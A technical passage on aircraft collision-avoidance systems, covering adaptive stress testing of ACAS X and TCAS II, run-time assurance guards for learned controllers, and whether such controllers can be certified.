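The simple noise model behind the early optimised logic illustrates a most likely failure. Suppose an intruder is 600 ft above the ownship and 20 seconds away, and the ownship holds its height. For an NMAC, the intruder has to lose 500 ft, which would take a steady downward acceleration of 2.5 ft/s². But early accelerations have more time to take effect, so the likeliest sequence starts at 3.7 ft/s² and falls to 0.1 ft/s² by the last second. With a standard deviation of 3 ft/s², this sequence is between five and six times as likely as the steady one.

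In a real test, the avoidance system responds to every disturbance, so no formula gives the answer. The FAA had also supplied ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal memory the researchers couldn't read or reset, so they had the search choose the seeds for the simulator's random numbers. The same seeds always produce the same encounter, so the search can return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds from the start.

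The algorithm is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the choices tried so far. For each encounter, it repeats these steps:

1. Start from the same initial positions and move through the tree one second at a time.
2. At a point visited $N$ times, try a new seed if the number tried there is below $0.5N^{0.85}$. After 100 visits, this limit is about 25.
3. Otherwise, choose the seed $x$ with the highest value of $Q(x) + 100\sqrt{\ln N / N_x}$, where $Q(x)$ is its average total reward so far and $N_x$ is the number of times the search has used it.
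4. On reaching a new point, finish the encounter with random seeds.
5. Update the averages along the path, and save the path if it is the best so far.

The square root in step 3 is large for seeds the search has rarely used, which stops the search from settling too early on the first promising path.

### What the searches found in ACAS X and TCAS

Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 repetitions each, and found NMACs in 18 of the 100. They also searched 100 encounters between three aircraft and found NMACs in 25 of the 100. These rates do not measure collision risk, because the search steers each encounter towards failure. Ordinary random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters, run on a laptop with the same time limits, found no NMACs.

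Many of the two-aircraft failures came from bad timing. In one, a pilot received a "climb" advisory, but the two aircraft crossed in height during the five seconds before the pilot responded. The climb then started from below the intruder, and a reversal came too late. In others, one aircraft turned hard while the other descended fast, or a level aircraft suddenly accelerated towards the other just before they passed. Some pilots flew against the advisory during the response delay and then obeyed it. ACAS X resolved most such cases, and usually failed only when the pilot's initial manoeuvre was very aggressive.

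The three-aircraft search exposed a flaw in the coordination scheme. Aircraft coordinate in pairs, so one aircraft can receive conflicting restrictions from the other two. That aircraft normally stays level while the others climb or descend around it. In some encounters, all three received conflicting restrictions, flew at the same vertical speed and gained no separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of the problem, which also affected TCAS, and both development teams were working on it.

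Lee and colleagues next ran ACAS X and TCAS II side by side on the same seeds, and rewarded the search when one system had an NMAC and the other did not. They call this differential stress testing. They used 2,700 starting encounters in each direction and kept the ten best paths from each.

| System with the NMAC | System that avoided it | Paths with an NMAC, out of 27,000 | Starting encounters that produced them, out of 2,700 |
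|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS II | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS II | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

Lee and colleagues find it reassuring that the search found 39% more NMACs for TCAS II than for ACAS X. But paths from the same starting encounter resemble each other, so the last column is the fairer comparison. ACAS X does better there too, though 22 against 10 is only borderline evidence of a real difference. Random simulations are a better guide to overall safety than this search. The paper cites FAA results on three sets of encounters, the largest containing 75 million, in which ACAS X had 17 to 54% fewer NMACs than TCAS II. In another set it also issued about half as many alerts.

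The side-by-side search is more useful for explaining why each system fails. ACAS X alerts later than TCAS II, which leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. In one encounter where ACAS X failed, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 4,800 ft per minute, and TCAS II prevented the NMAC by alerting both crews earlier. TCAS II tended to fail by reversing its advisories. In one encounter, the two aircraft met almost head-on and crossed in altitude just as the first advisories came. Following those advisories brought the aircraft closer together, and TCAS II reversed the advisories. The pilots' delay in responding led to a second crossing and then a third, where the NMAC occurred.

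Developers have since used adaptive stress testing on flight management systems, self-driving cars and large language models, according to Katz and colleagues.

### When the search finds nothing

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) states that the ACAS X searches are meant to ensure that the system is robust enough to replace TCAS. The searches alone can't establish this. In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, the search found no NMAC. Lee and colleagues say that either no NMAC was reachable from those starting positions or the search missed it. The second possibility is a real concern because, in their comparison with random simulation, the number of NMACs found kept rising with computing time.

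A search that finds no failures is in one way weaker evidence than a random test that finds none. The search doesn't draw its paths at random from the traffic model, so the rule of three can't be used to bound the failure rate. The search is also rewarded for bringing the aircraft closer together, so it may concentrate on near misses elsewhere and not find a failure in which they first move apart and then turn back towards each other.

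A search can't find failures that the simulator can't produce. In the ACAS X searches, the sensors were perfect, all aircraft carried the same avoidance system, and every pilot obeyed each advisory after a fixed delay. The searches therefore couldn't produce an intruder without avoidance equipment, or a crew that keeps descending after a "climb" advisory, as the Tupolev's did at Überlingen. The pilots' own manoeuvres came from the same American encounter model that supplied the two-aircraft starting positions, so the search could only rearrange behaviour already in that model.

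The ranking of failures depends on the model too. In the noise example, the intruder's 500 ft descent is 0.5% as likely as undisturbed flight if the standard deviation is 3 ft/s², but 48% as likely if it is 8 ft/s². Suppose an altimeter error could cause the same NMAC and is 5% as likely as undisturbed flight. The search would report the altimeter error as the most likely failure under the first model and the descent under the second. Engineers would therefore start by fixing different things, even though the avoidance system is the same.

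Lee and colleagues found such an error in their own results. Their simulator left out the effect of traffic alerts on pilots. A pilot who has received an alert is less likely to accelerate towards the other aircraft at the last moment, so the researchers consider failures that involve this even rarer than the model predicted. The search also takes the starting positions as given. In one failure, the aircraft were initially flying away from each other but turning back towards each other, and it was unclear whether they could have reached those positions in normal flight.

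Flying the system in real traffic tests some of what a simulator leaves out. Katz and colleagues describe a nine-month evaluation of ACAS Xa in flights across the United States. It showed that the developers needed to change the traffic alert logic and adjust how the system tracks other aircraft. But such flights mostly encounter ordinary traffic, so they reveal nuisance alerts and tracking errors much more readily than rare collisions.

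### Retraining on the failures

When a search finds a failure, engineers can correct it by hand or, for a learned policy, add the encounter to the training traffic. Both options have drawbacks. For example, Lee and colleagues note that ACAS X could handle sudden last-moment manoeuvres better if it alerted earlier, but it would also issue more advisories in encounters that would have ended safely.

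Retraining has the same drawback, though it is harder to see. Suppose violent manoeuvres occur in 1 encounter in 10,000, and the developers put them into half of the training encounters. The policy then learns to fly in traffic where violent intruders are 5,000 times as common as in reality, and it will probably alert far too often. Weighting each encounter by its true frequency corrects this, but the violent ones then have very little influence on training. The designer has to decide how much extra caution violent intruders justify, which again depends on how common they are.

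Changing a network's weights can also alter its behaviour in encounters unrelated to the failure. Differential stress testing can help by using the old policy as a baseline and searching for NMACs that it avoids but the retrained policy does not.

Repeated retraining makes the search less informative. Suppose a policy has 20 separate weaknesses. The search can find 15 of them, each with a 50% chance per round, and the other five involve intruders that the simulator can't produce. If the developers fix every weakness they find and introduce no new ones, fewer than one of the 15 remains on average after five rounds. A sixth search will probably find nothing, even though the other five weaknesses remain.

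Stroeve raises this objection to tuning and testing ACAS X on the same simulator. Developers can reduce the problem by keeping one traffic model out of training and using it only for the final search. That model should include intruders that the training simulator lacked, such as aircraft whose crews disobey and aircraft without transponders. If the developers then retrain on what the search finds, they need another model for the next test.

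## Run-time assurance: a simple fallback that guards a learned controller

Retraining can remove the failures that a search finds, but it can't prove that none remain. Run-time assurance doesn't require that proof. A simpler system monitors the aircraft in flight and takes control from the learned controller when the aircraft is about to violate a safety condition. Engineers then have to prove only that the simpler system works and takes over in time.

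### The parts of the system

The basic design is called Simplex. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes its original form. An unverified "advanced" controller normally runs the machine. If leaving it in control could soon lead to a safety violation, a decision module switches to a "baseline" controller that engineers have proved safe. Dutle, Muñoz and Crespo (2024), of NASA, classify Simplex as one kind of run-time assurance and report growing interest in it as a way to bring machine learning into aircraft.

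The aviation version is F3269, from the standards organisation ASTM International. ASTM approved the first edition in 2017, for unmanned aircraft only. The edition that ASTM lists as active is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems Containing Complex Functions* (2021). Its committee still had unmanned aircraft mainly in mind, but allows for use on crewed ones. The system has five parts:

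| Part | What it does | Must engineers assure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Flies the aircraft most of the time | No |
| Input manager | Rejects data that are out of range or inconsistent | Yes |
| Safety monitor | Detects that the aircraft is heading out of its safe limits | Yes |
| Recovery function (the fallback) | Flies a simple manoeuvre that keeps the aircraft safe | Yes |
| Switch | Passes on the commands of one controller at a time | Yes |

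The complex function can be a neural network, a non-deterministic algorithm or a person. ASTM's example is the automatic ground collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s, which takes over from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The system contains no machine learning, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023). The paper also describes run-time assurance as the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers.

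A Safety Net also overrides a neural network, but it does so whenever the network departs from a table, whereas run-time assurance lets the network do anything that still leaves the fallback a way to escape. Developers can therefore improve the network after certification with little change to the approval. The standard warns against using the fallback as an excuse for a poor network.

The guarantee applies only where the fallback and the monitor both work. If $D_{RF_i}$ is the set of situations in which engineers have proved fallback $i$ safe, and $D_{M_j}$ the set in which they have proved that monitor $j$ detects trouble, then the system covers

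$$D_{RTA} = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big)$$

ASTM requires designers to ensure the system is used only inside this set. A glider that no sensor detects is outside the set, no matter how good the fallback is.

### When the monitor has to switch

An aircraft can't change its path instantly, so the monitor has to switch well before a collision is close. Let $x$ be the present state of both aircraft, $u$ the learned controller's next action, and $w$ the intruder's next action, which the designer assumes lies in a set $W$. The function $f$ gives the state one step later. Let $R$ be the set of states from which the fallback, if it takes over at once, avoids an NMAC whatever actions from $W$ the intruder takes from then on. The monitor may allow $u$ only if

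$$f(x, u, w) \in R \quad \text{for every } w \in W$$

Mehmood and colleagues call a command recoverable if it leaves such an escape. If the learned controller proposes any other command, the fallback takes over immediately.

To prove that this works, suppose the aircraft starts in $R$. If the monitor allows the learned controller's action, the aircraft is still in $R$ one step later. If the monitor rejects the action, the aircraft is still in $R$ when the fallback takes over, so the fallback can avoid the intruder. The proof doesn't depend on how the learned controller chose its action, so it holds even if the controller is random, badly trained or faulty.

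But the argument depends on $W$ in both the condition and the definition of $R$. If the intruder climbs faster than $W$ allows, the aircraft can leave $R$ in a single step, and the fallback may then fail. The assumption about intruders has therefore moved from the training traffic to the monitor. This is still an improvement, because an engineer can read and dispute a limit such as "no more than 1,200 ft per minute" much more easily than an assumption implicit in a network's weights.

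### How early the fallback must take over

Suppose the fallback is the climb from the worst-case design example, which starts after five seconds and builds up to 1,500 ft per minute. For the guarantee to hold, the fallback must take over about 16 seconds before the aircraft pass if the intruder's vertical speed is at most 500 ft per minute, and about 53 seconds before if the limit is 1,200 ft per minute. If the limit is 1,500 ft per minute or more, no takeover time is early enough.

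A learned controller that starts handling the encounter a minute before the aircraft pass would therefore have 44 seconds to act in the first case but only 7 in the second. Limits wide enough to cover nearly every intruder may leave the learned controller almost no time to act.

The takeover time also depends on the fallback's delay and on what the ownship is doing at the time:

| Fallback | Takeover time, intruder limited to 500 ft/min | Takeover time, intruder limited to 1,200 ft/min |
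|---|---|---|
| Climbs after 5 s, from level flight | 16 s | 53 s |
| Climbs after 1 s, from level flight | 10 s | 33 s |
| Climbs after 5 s, from a descent at 1,500 ft/min | 30 s | 101 s |
| Continues a descent at 1,500 ft/min | 6 s | 20 s |

An automatic fallback with a one-second delay gives the learned controller much more time than a pilot who takes five seconds. The third row shows why the monitor has to check each action before the aircraft carries it out. If the learned controller starts a descent and the only fallback is a climb, the climb must begin almost twice as early. A second fallback that continues the descent avoids this, which is why ASTM's coverage formula combines the situations that several fallbacks can handle.

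The learned controller can also postpone the takeover by climbing. With 20 seconds left and an intruder limited to 1,200 ft per minute, the monitor can leave it in control if the ownship is level and at least 164 ft above the intruder. A good controller would rarely trigger the fallback, because it would already have made room for the escape.

### Noticing an intruder that leaves its limits

Assuming narrow limits on the intruder's behaviour lets the learned controller keep control for longer, but a real intruder is more likely to exceed them. A designer can therefore add a second monitor that checks whether the intruder stays within those limits.

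One method, multiple-model tracking, runs several motion models side by side, such as straight flight, a turn and a climb, and gives more weight to those that predict the latest measurements well. The system in Sabatini, Moore and Hill's *Avionics-Based GNSS Integrity Augmentation for Unmanned Aerial Systems Sense-and-Avoid* uses such a tracker to predict an intruder's path, and starts an avoidance manoeuvre when the estimated risk of an NMAC exceeds a threshold.

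Recognising a manoeuvre takes time. Suppose a tracker compares level flight with a climb at 1,500 ft per minute, and initially gives level flight a probability of 95%. Its altitude measurements have a standard deviation of 25 ft. If the intruder starts to climb and every measurement falls exactly on the climbing path, the probability of a climb rises to 8% after one second, 39% after two and 98% after three. Because the probabilities always add up to 100%, the tracker still assigns an intruder that fits none of its models to whichever model fits best.

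An out-of-distribution test can catch that intruder because it measures how far a movement lies from anything in the recorded traffic. The designer might set the alarm at a level that only 1% of ordinary measurements exceed. This fixes the false-alarm rate for each measurement, but it doesn't show what share of dangerous intruders the test will detect. If the test runs every second for 40 seconds and the results are independent, about a third of ordinary encounters will set off at least one false alarm. To limit false alarms to 1% of encounters, the designer would need a higher alarm level, one that only about 1 in 4,000 ordinary measurements exceed, and this would slow detection.

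Conformal prediction turns past errors into a limit with a stated probability. The designer takes $n$ recorded encounters and measures how wrong the prediction was in each. To cover a share $1-\alpha$ of new encounters, the limit is the error ranked

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

counting from the smallest. With 999 encounters and $\alpha$ = 0.01, this is the 990th. If that error is 300 ft, the next intruder will end up within 300 ft of its predicted height with a probability of at least 99%. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. But the new encounter must be exchangeable with the recorded ones, which means that it could equally well have been one of them.

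*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) applies this method to warn test pilots of coming safety violations. Its monitor is calibrated on simulated flights, and the uncertainty is about the pilot's own aircraft. With traffic, the method is weak because its guarantee is an average over all encounters. If 1% of encounters involve crews with conflicting instructions, the 300 ft limit could fail in all of those encounters and the 99% guarantee would still hold.

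| Method | What it guarantees | Assumption a hostile intruder breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-model tracking | Correct probabilities, if the models and their settings are right | That one of the models describes the intruder |
| Out-of-distribution test | A known false-alarm rate in ordinary traffic | That a dangerous intruder looks unusual early enough |
| Conformal prediction | A limit that holds in a stated share of encounters | That new intruders come from the same population as the recorded ones |

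An alarm can come too late even when the intruder isn't hostile. Suppose the designer assumed a limit of 500 ft per minute, so the fallback takes over 16 seconds before the aircraft pass, just as the intruder starts to climb at 1,200 ft per minute. The ownship gains 236 ft and the intruder 320 ft, so they pass 84 ft apart vertically. A tracker that needs three seconds to recognise the climb would do so with 13 seconds left, but the fallback needed 53. The system can still try a stronger climb or a descent, but the original guarantee no longer applies. These monitors are therefore more useful for widening the limits early in an encounter than for correcting a fallback that has already started.

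### Tests of guarded controllers

The 2026 study *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* tested two guards in simulated traffic. About 65 delivery drones per episode flew along crossing and merging routes, and a learned policy controlled their speeds. An adversary corrupted the satellite-based positions by up to 60 m in each direction and the speeds by up to 2 m/s, to make intruders seem farther away and hide that they were closing in. The study counted any approach within 100 m as an NMAC.

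Both guards first calculate the most dangerous positions and speeds that fit the corrupted data. The "action filter" then overrides the policy if its action fails a safety condition. The condition uses the safety margin

$$h = \|r\|^2 - 100^2 + \alpha\, r \cdot v$$

where $r$ is the position of one drone relative to the other in metres, $v$ is their relative velocity, and $\alpha$ sets how much the closing speed counts. The margin must not shrink by more than a fifth in one second. The "observation filter" overrides nothing. It gives the policy the pessimistic positions and speeds as input and lets it choose its own response.

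The action filter made no measurable difference to the number of NMACs. At its most cautious setting it overrode nearly every action when the data were only slightly corrupted, and still didn't help. The observation filter worked much better:

| Strength of corruption (0 to 1) | NMACs per episode, no filter | NMACs per episode, observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
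| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Average over all levels | 0.24 | 0.02 |

Each figure comes from 100 episodes. NMACs rose from two to eight with clean data, which is only borderline evidence of harm, but the fall from 31 to one at medium corruption is clear. The benefit depends on setting the filter to assume enough corruption, because a filter set for very little left the NMAC rate high.

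The study's explanation is that the action filter looks only one second ahead and interrupts manoeuvres that the policy had learned to carry out over many seconds. The filter's condition was probably also too weak. Some action nearly always satisfied it, yet NMACs happened as often as before, whereas the drones would almost never have come within 100 m of each other if $h$ had stayed positive throughout. The filter predicts the next second as if the intruder will hold its speed, and once $h$ is negative it requires only a gradual recovery. It therefore did not meet the switching condition, which requires a proved escape from every intruder action within the limits.

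The observation filter has no independent fallback either, so its safety still depends on the learned policy. Its success is also little evidence of how it would handle erratic intruders, since the adversary changed only the reported positions and speeds, and every drone followed the same cooperative policy. Robust training is an alternative to filtering. The policy in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* kept NMACs near zero up to a corruption strength of about 0.35, but it was trained with a different model of corruption, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

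Flight tests have shown that a guard can work on a fast aircraft, though the tests included no other traffic. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested one on a modified F-16 in September 2024. In five flights with 14 test points, a human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The guard kept the aircraft within its altitude limits and out of forbidden airspace every time. The g-force briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g because the guard's model simplified how the aircraft responds. Avoiding other aircraft is future work, and it will be harder because they can move towards the guarded aircraft, unlike a fixed boundary.

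*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) analyses the hazards of a hypothetical flight test closer to the real problem. A neural network would fly a wingman into formation with a crewed aircraft, while a guard kept the two from colliding. The paper predates any such system, so it has no flight results, but it shows that guards can interfere with each other. The test would have three guards, including a human safety pilot, and the automatic collision guard would have to act within the limits of the other two.

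### Late and repeated switching

A fallback that takes over late may not have time to work. In the vertical example with an intruder limited to 500 ft per minute, each second of delay reduces the guaranteed separation by about 17 ft. A monitor that switches three seconds late leaves only 50 ft. ASTM therefore requires designers to add up every delay, from the sensor to the end of the recovery, and recommends a safety margin. A larger margin causes more false takeovers, so ASTM also tells designers to specify an acceptable false-alarm rate.

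Repeated switching is the opposite problem. The fallback climbs until the condition holds again, the learned controller takes over and descends, and the fallback has to climb once more. If the fallback waits five seconds each time, the aircraft may gain very little height. ASTM tells designers to prevent this but leaves the method to them. One solution is to return control only when the margin is much larger than the one that triggered the takeover, or only after the intruder has passed.

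Singletary and colleagues avoided sudden switches by blending the two sets of commands:

$$\text{command} = (1-\lambda)\,\text{pilot} + \lambda\,\text{fallback}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

Here $h$ is the safety margin that the fallback would leave if it took over now, and $\beta$ sets how quickly control shifts. $\lambda$ rises from almost zero far from a limit, where the pilot flies normally, to 1 at the limit. The F-16 still bounced gently up and down while the pilot pushed against an altitude limit. The researchers could have reduced this by giving the pilot less control near the limit, but chose not to.

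Blending works better for keeping an aircraft below a ceiling or within a boundary than for avoiding an intruder. If the learned controller commands a descent and the fallback commands a climb, an equal blend produces level flight, which may lead straight to the intruder. The method remains safe in theory because the fallback has full control by the time the margin reaches zero, but the blend can use up that margin faster than either manoeuvre alone. Another option is a filter that passes safe commands unchanged and alters unsafe ones as little as possible. Hobbs (2023) examines this option against US military airworthiness criteria.

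The learned controller must also be able to resume control after an override, when the aircraft may be in a situation that the controller never encountered in training. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) addresses this problem for learned navigation.

### Several intruders and an unproven fallback

A manoeuvre that avoids one intruder can bring the aircraft too close to another. In the vertical example, a climb that starts 25 seconds before the aircraft pass gains 461 ft. If a second intruder is flying level 500 ft above the ownship's starting altitude and passes at the same moment, the ownship ends up 39 ft below it. A monitor that checked only the first intruder would approve this climb. The switching condition therefore requires a single fallback manoeuvre that avoids all the intruders, and in crowded airspace there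 may be no such manoeuvre.

In many designs the fallback is itself unproven. Aziz and Wei rely on TCAS or ACAS X to take over when the speed changes chosen by their learned controller fail. Neither system guarantees an escape from every intruder. TCAS II gives 25 seconds' warning at 8,000 ft, which is too short if the intruder can climb fast.

Mehmood and colleagues found a way to use a fallback controller that nobody has proved safe. At each step, the fallback proposes a complete plan that begins with the learned controller's next action and ends in a permanently safe state. The decision module simulates the plan and accepts it only if every step is safe. If the module rejects the plan or runs out of time, the aircraft follows the last plan that passed. As long as the first plan is safe and the check is correct, the aircraft stays safe whatever the two controllers propose.

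They tested this on simulated F-16s flying towards each other across a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks based on an early ACAS Xu, which its designers had developed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. The check required 1,500 ft of separation:

| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, with checked plans |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
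| 15 | Unsafe | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone kept the aircraft much farther apart but forced larger detours. The checked version let them fly almost straight until they came near the limit. With 15 aircraft, the checked version produced a pattern resembling a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

The check takes a lot of computing. The researchers' laptop could simulate one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time, and the system chose a new action every two seconds. In those two seconds, a single processor simulating all 15 aircraft could look only about seven seconds ahead. The stored plan protects the aircraft when a check takes too long, but a system that often ran out of time would rarely use the learned controller.

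The larger difficulty is that one system planned for every aircraft in these tests, so the simulation could predict each aircraft's motion exactly. The check accepted a plan once the aircraft were moving apart in nearly straight flight, but an independent intruder could then turn back and make the plan unsafe. To cover this case, the decision module would have to check the plan against every intruder action in $W$. A fixed plan can't respond to the intruder, so it will pass this stricter check in fewer situations than a fallback that reacts. The monitor will therefore have to take control from the learned controller earlier.

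## Whether such a controller can be certified

A run-time guard reduces what engineers have to prove about a learned controller, but a regulator still has to accept the guard's limits on intruders. Without a guard, the regulator has to accept the learned policy itself. A sceptic can argue that neither is possible:

1. A regulator may approve a controller only on evidence that it meets its requirements in all foreseeable conditions.
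2. Requirements for avoiding other aircraft contain a description of how those aircraft behave.
3. No such description is complete.
4. The evidence for a learned policy covers only conditions like those in its training and tests.

Together, these premises imply that nobody can show that a learned avoidance controller complies. But only the last premise is about learning. The others apply equally to TCAS II, which regulators approved decades ago, so at least one of them must be stricter than what regulators require.

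### How much regulators ask for

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects a machine learning system to meet its performance targets consistently under all foreseeable conditions. Christensen and colleagues add that EASA wants evidence for the whole operational design domain (ODD), the declared conditions in which a system should work, including rare and extreme cases. No finite set of tests can provide this evidence for a large domain.

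But a performance target can allow failures. Regulators accepted version 7.0 of TCAS II, which in the American traffic model still left 12.46% of the NMACs with intruders that had a transponder but no TCAS. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a draft standard for machine learning, likewise equates safety with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model* asks for evidence on all defined operating scenarios, but not on all possible ones.

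Allowing failures makes the requirement achievable, but a failure rate is an average over a population of encounters that somebody has to choose. If regulators had required a risk ratio below 15% against intruders without TCAS, version 7.0 would have passed in the American model and failed in the European one, where its risk ratio was 23.1%.

### Requirements that never mention intruders

Some requirements refer only to what the ownship can observe now, such as "Turn right if another aircraft approaches head-on" or the much longer ACAS X table. An engineer can check that a network gives the table's advisories without assuming anything about how intruders fly, and a Safety Net guarantees this match at every table entry.

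ARP4754 also calls for reasons to think that the requirements are correct and complete. The justification for turning right is that the other pilot will turn right too, and each table entry is based on a traffic model. The Überlingen collision showed that the TCAS II logic relied too heavily on both crews obeying their advisories.

A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no table to match, so its requirements remain general, such as a maximum risk ratio. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges that engineers may find it difficult to describe a data-driven system's behaviour fully in detailed requirements. A general requirement can't leave out intruders, because the risk ratio depends on them. The sceptic is therefore right that the requirements contain a description of other aircraft, and if the controller has no table, that description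 is hard to set aside even during testing.

### Working with an incomplete description

Aviation regulators often accept incomplete descriptions of the outside world. American rules require an airliner to be able to complete its flight after hitting a four-pound bird at cruising speed, though many geese weigh more than twice that. Regulators chose a weight that covers most strikes, without a list of every bird an airliner might meet, and accepted the remaining risk.

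The same approach can work for intruders if the description doesn't understate the dangerous ones. Suppose no kind of encounter is more than $k$ times as common in the air as in the tests. Then

$$P_{\text{air}}(\text{NMAC}) \le k\, P_{\text{test}}(\text{NMAC})$$

If three million simulated encounters produce no NMAC, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the rate in the tests is below 1 in a million. With $k = 20$, the rate in the air is below 20 in a million, even if the test proportions are badly wrong.

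A designer can use this by including dangerous intruders in the tests more often than seems necessary. Suppose crews with conflicting instructions appear in 1 real encounter in 10,000, and the designer puts them into 1 test encounter in 100. Ordinary encounters are then about 1% rarer in the tests than in the air, so $k$ is only 1.01. If the designer's estimate is wrong and these crews appear in as many as 1 real encounter in 5, $k$ is 20, which still gives a usable limit.

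If a test omits a kind of encounter, $k$ is infinite and there is no limit. Kinds must also be defined specifically, because a test in which every disobedient crew reacts after five seconds omits crews that react after ten. The sceptic's premise is therefore true but stronger than the argument needs. A regulator can work with a test that has the wrong proportions of encounters, but not with one that omits a group of dangerous intruders common enough to matter.

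Finding those groups is harder with intruders than with birds because a crew's response to an advisory, unlike a bird's weight, depends on airline training. New rules, new kinds of aircraft and the avoidance system itself can also change how intruders fly after engineers have finished the description.

### Evidence beyond the tested encounters

Part of the evidence for certifying hand-written software is how much of the code the tests exercised. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that this measure is useless for a neural network. Every neuron takes part in every calculation, so a single test case can give 100% coverage.

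Other methods give evidence about untested encounters. Tools such as Reluplex can prove that a property holds for every input in a region. EASA asks for a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse a model can do on new data than on the data its developers used. With a guard like the one ASTM F3269 describes, the safety claim depends on the monitor and the fallback rather than the policy.

Each of these methods extends a claim from the tested encounters to all encounters of a specified kind. A proof about a whole encounter and a guard both need limits on the intruder's movement, while a generalisation bound normally assumes that new encounters come from the same population as the old ones. Evidence can therefore extend beyond the tested inputs, contrary to one reading of the sceptic's last premise. The premise is true if it means that the evidence holds only under the assumptions about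 intruders, but that also applies to hand-written rules.

TCAS II projects both aircraft in a straight line, so an engineer who has read the logic can predict that a late manoeuvre by the intruder will cause trouble, and can calculate roughly how late is too late. A trained network, by contrast, may have no short description of its weaknesses. Engineers can test it on any encounter they think of, but they have less to guide them towards encounters they haven't thought of.

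Those runs take place almost entirely in simulators, so the simulators need supporting evidence too. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026), which covers simulators that are themselves learned from data, argues that a simulator needs enough fidelity for its declared use, and that below this level the evaluation fails rather than just losing numerical accuracy. It also argues that the simulated world must respond realistically to the actions the policy under test selects.

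That condition is hard to meet for air traffic. Radar recordings contain many examples of intruders near an aircraft climbing or descending on a TCAS advisory, but few, if any, near one that keeps changing speed in steps of 5 knots, as Aziz and Wei's policy can. A simulator could therefore be accurate enough for testing ACAS X but not for testing a learned policy.

*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a British simulator for training AI agents to control air traffic. The researchers give evidence that its probabilistic simulation of real airspace sectors is accurate, and that it faithfully reproduces exercises from the course on which NATS, the British air traffic provider, assesses trainee controllers. They treat the simulator as a stand-alone system and leave its interaction with AI agents to later work. Starting with the simulator is sensible, but when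 intruders are reactive, much of the uncertainty lies in that interaction.

### How ACAS X gained approval

ACAS X is the best counterexample to the sceptic's general argument. Nobody wrote its table by hand, and the table depends on an incomplete model of intruders, yet regulators accepted it. The evidence came from five places:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
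| A published standard with the logic and the finished table | That each manufacturer's unit gives the agreed advisories | That the advisories are good |
| Agreed risk measures, applied to millions of simulated encounters | How safe the system is for a given model of intruders | Whether the model is right |
| 279 scripted encounters in two developmental flight tests | That the equipment works in the air | The rate of rare failures |
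| A nine-month operational evaluation | Nuisance alerts and tracking errors in ordinary traffic | Behaviour in very rare encounters |
| Monitoring in service | Failures that everyone missed | Anything before the system is in use |

The flight tests were too small to measure safety. Even if all 279 encounters had gone perfectly, the rule of three would only put the failure rate below about 1%. In the American traffic model, about 3 encounters in 1,000 end in an NMAC with no avoidance system, so 279 encounters would contain fewer than one on average even without ACAS X. A test with no NMACs is therefore weak evidence of how much the system helps. A scripted intruder is also predictable in one important way, because its pilot has agreed beforehand what to do.

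In-service monitoring can lead to a correction only after a problem has appeared, and the correction can take years, as it did for the missing reversal in TCAS II.

That leaves simulation as the main evidence that ACAS X reduces collisions. Much of it compared ACAS X with TCAS II in the same encounters. Some errors in the traffic model matter less in such a comparison because they affect both systems. The comparison can still mislead if the model omits encounters in which ACAS X performs worse. For example, ACAS X alerts later than TCAS II, so a model with too few fast climbs and descents would overstate its safety.

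Developers could collect all five kinds of evidence for a learned policy. Regulators have already accepted a statistical description of intruders and a controller that nobody wrote line by line. This precedent shows that such a controller can gain approval, but it doesn't show that a learned policy would.

### A policy with no public table

An engineer who doubts an ACAS X advisory can look up the table's scores for the alternatives, and anyone with the traffic model and the penalties could recalculate those scores. A policy trained by reinforcement learning may also score each action, but nobody can recalculate its scores without repeating the training, and another training run may produce a different policy.

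All aircraft with ACAS Xa also use the same table. If five manufacturers each trained their own policy, there would be 15 pairings to test, counting each policy with itself. A retrained version of one policy would add six pairings if the older version stayed in service. In Aziz and Wei's tests, every aircraft ran the same policy, so they covered only one pairing.

Independent testing would also be harder. EUROCONTROL could validate ACAS Xa itself because the standard is available outside the companies that sell the equipment. A manufacturer may want to keep its trained policy secret, in which case only the manufacturer and the regulator could test it.

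Some of these problems come from secrecy rather than learning. A frozen network is a list of numbers, and a standards committee could publish it as easily as a table. Every manufacturer would then install the same policy, and anyone could test it. The committee could also publish the training simulator. That would make the policy more open than ACAS Xa in one respect, because the published ACAS Xa standard omits the traffic model and penalties used to compute the table. Publication still wouldn't explain why the network chooses a particular advisory.

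### Europe's proposed rules

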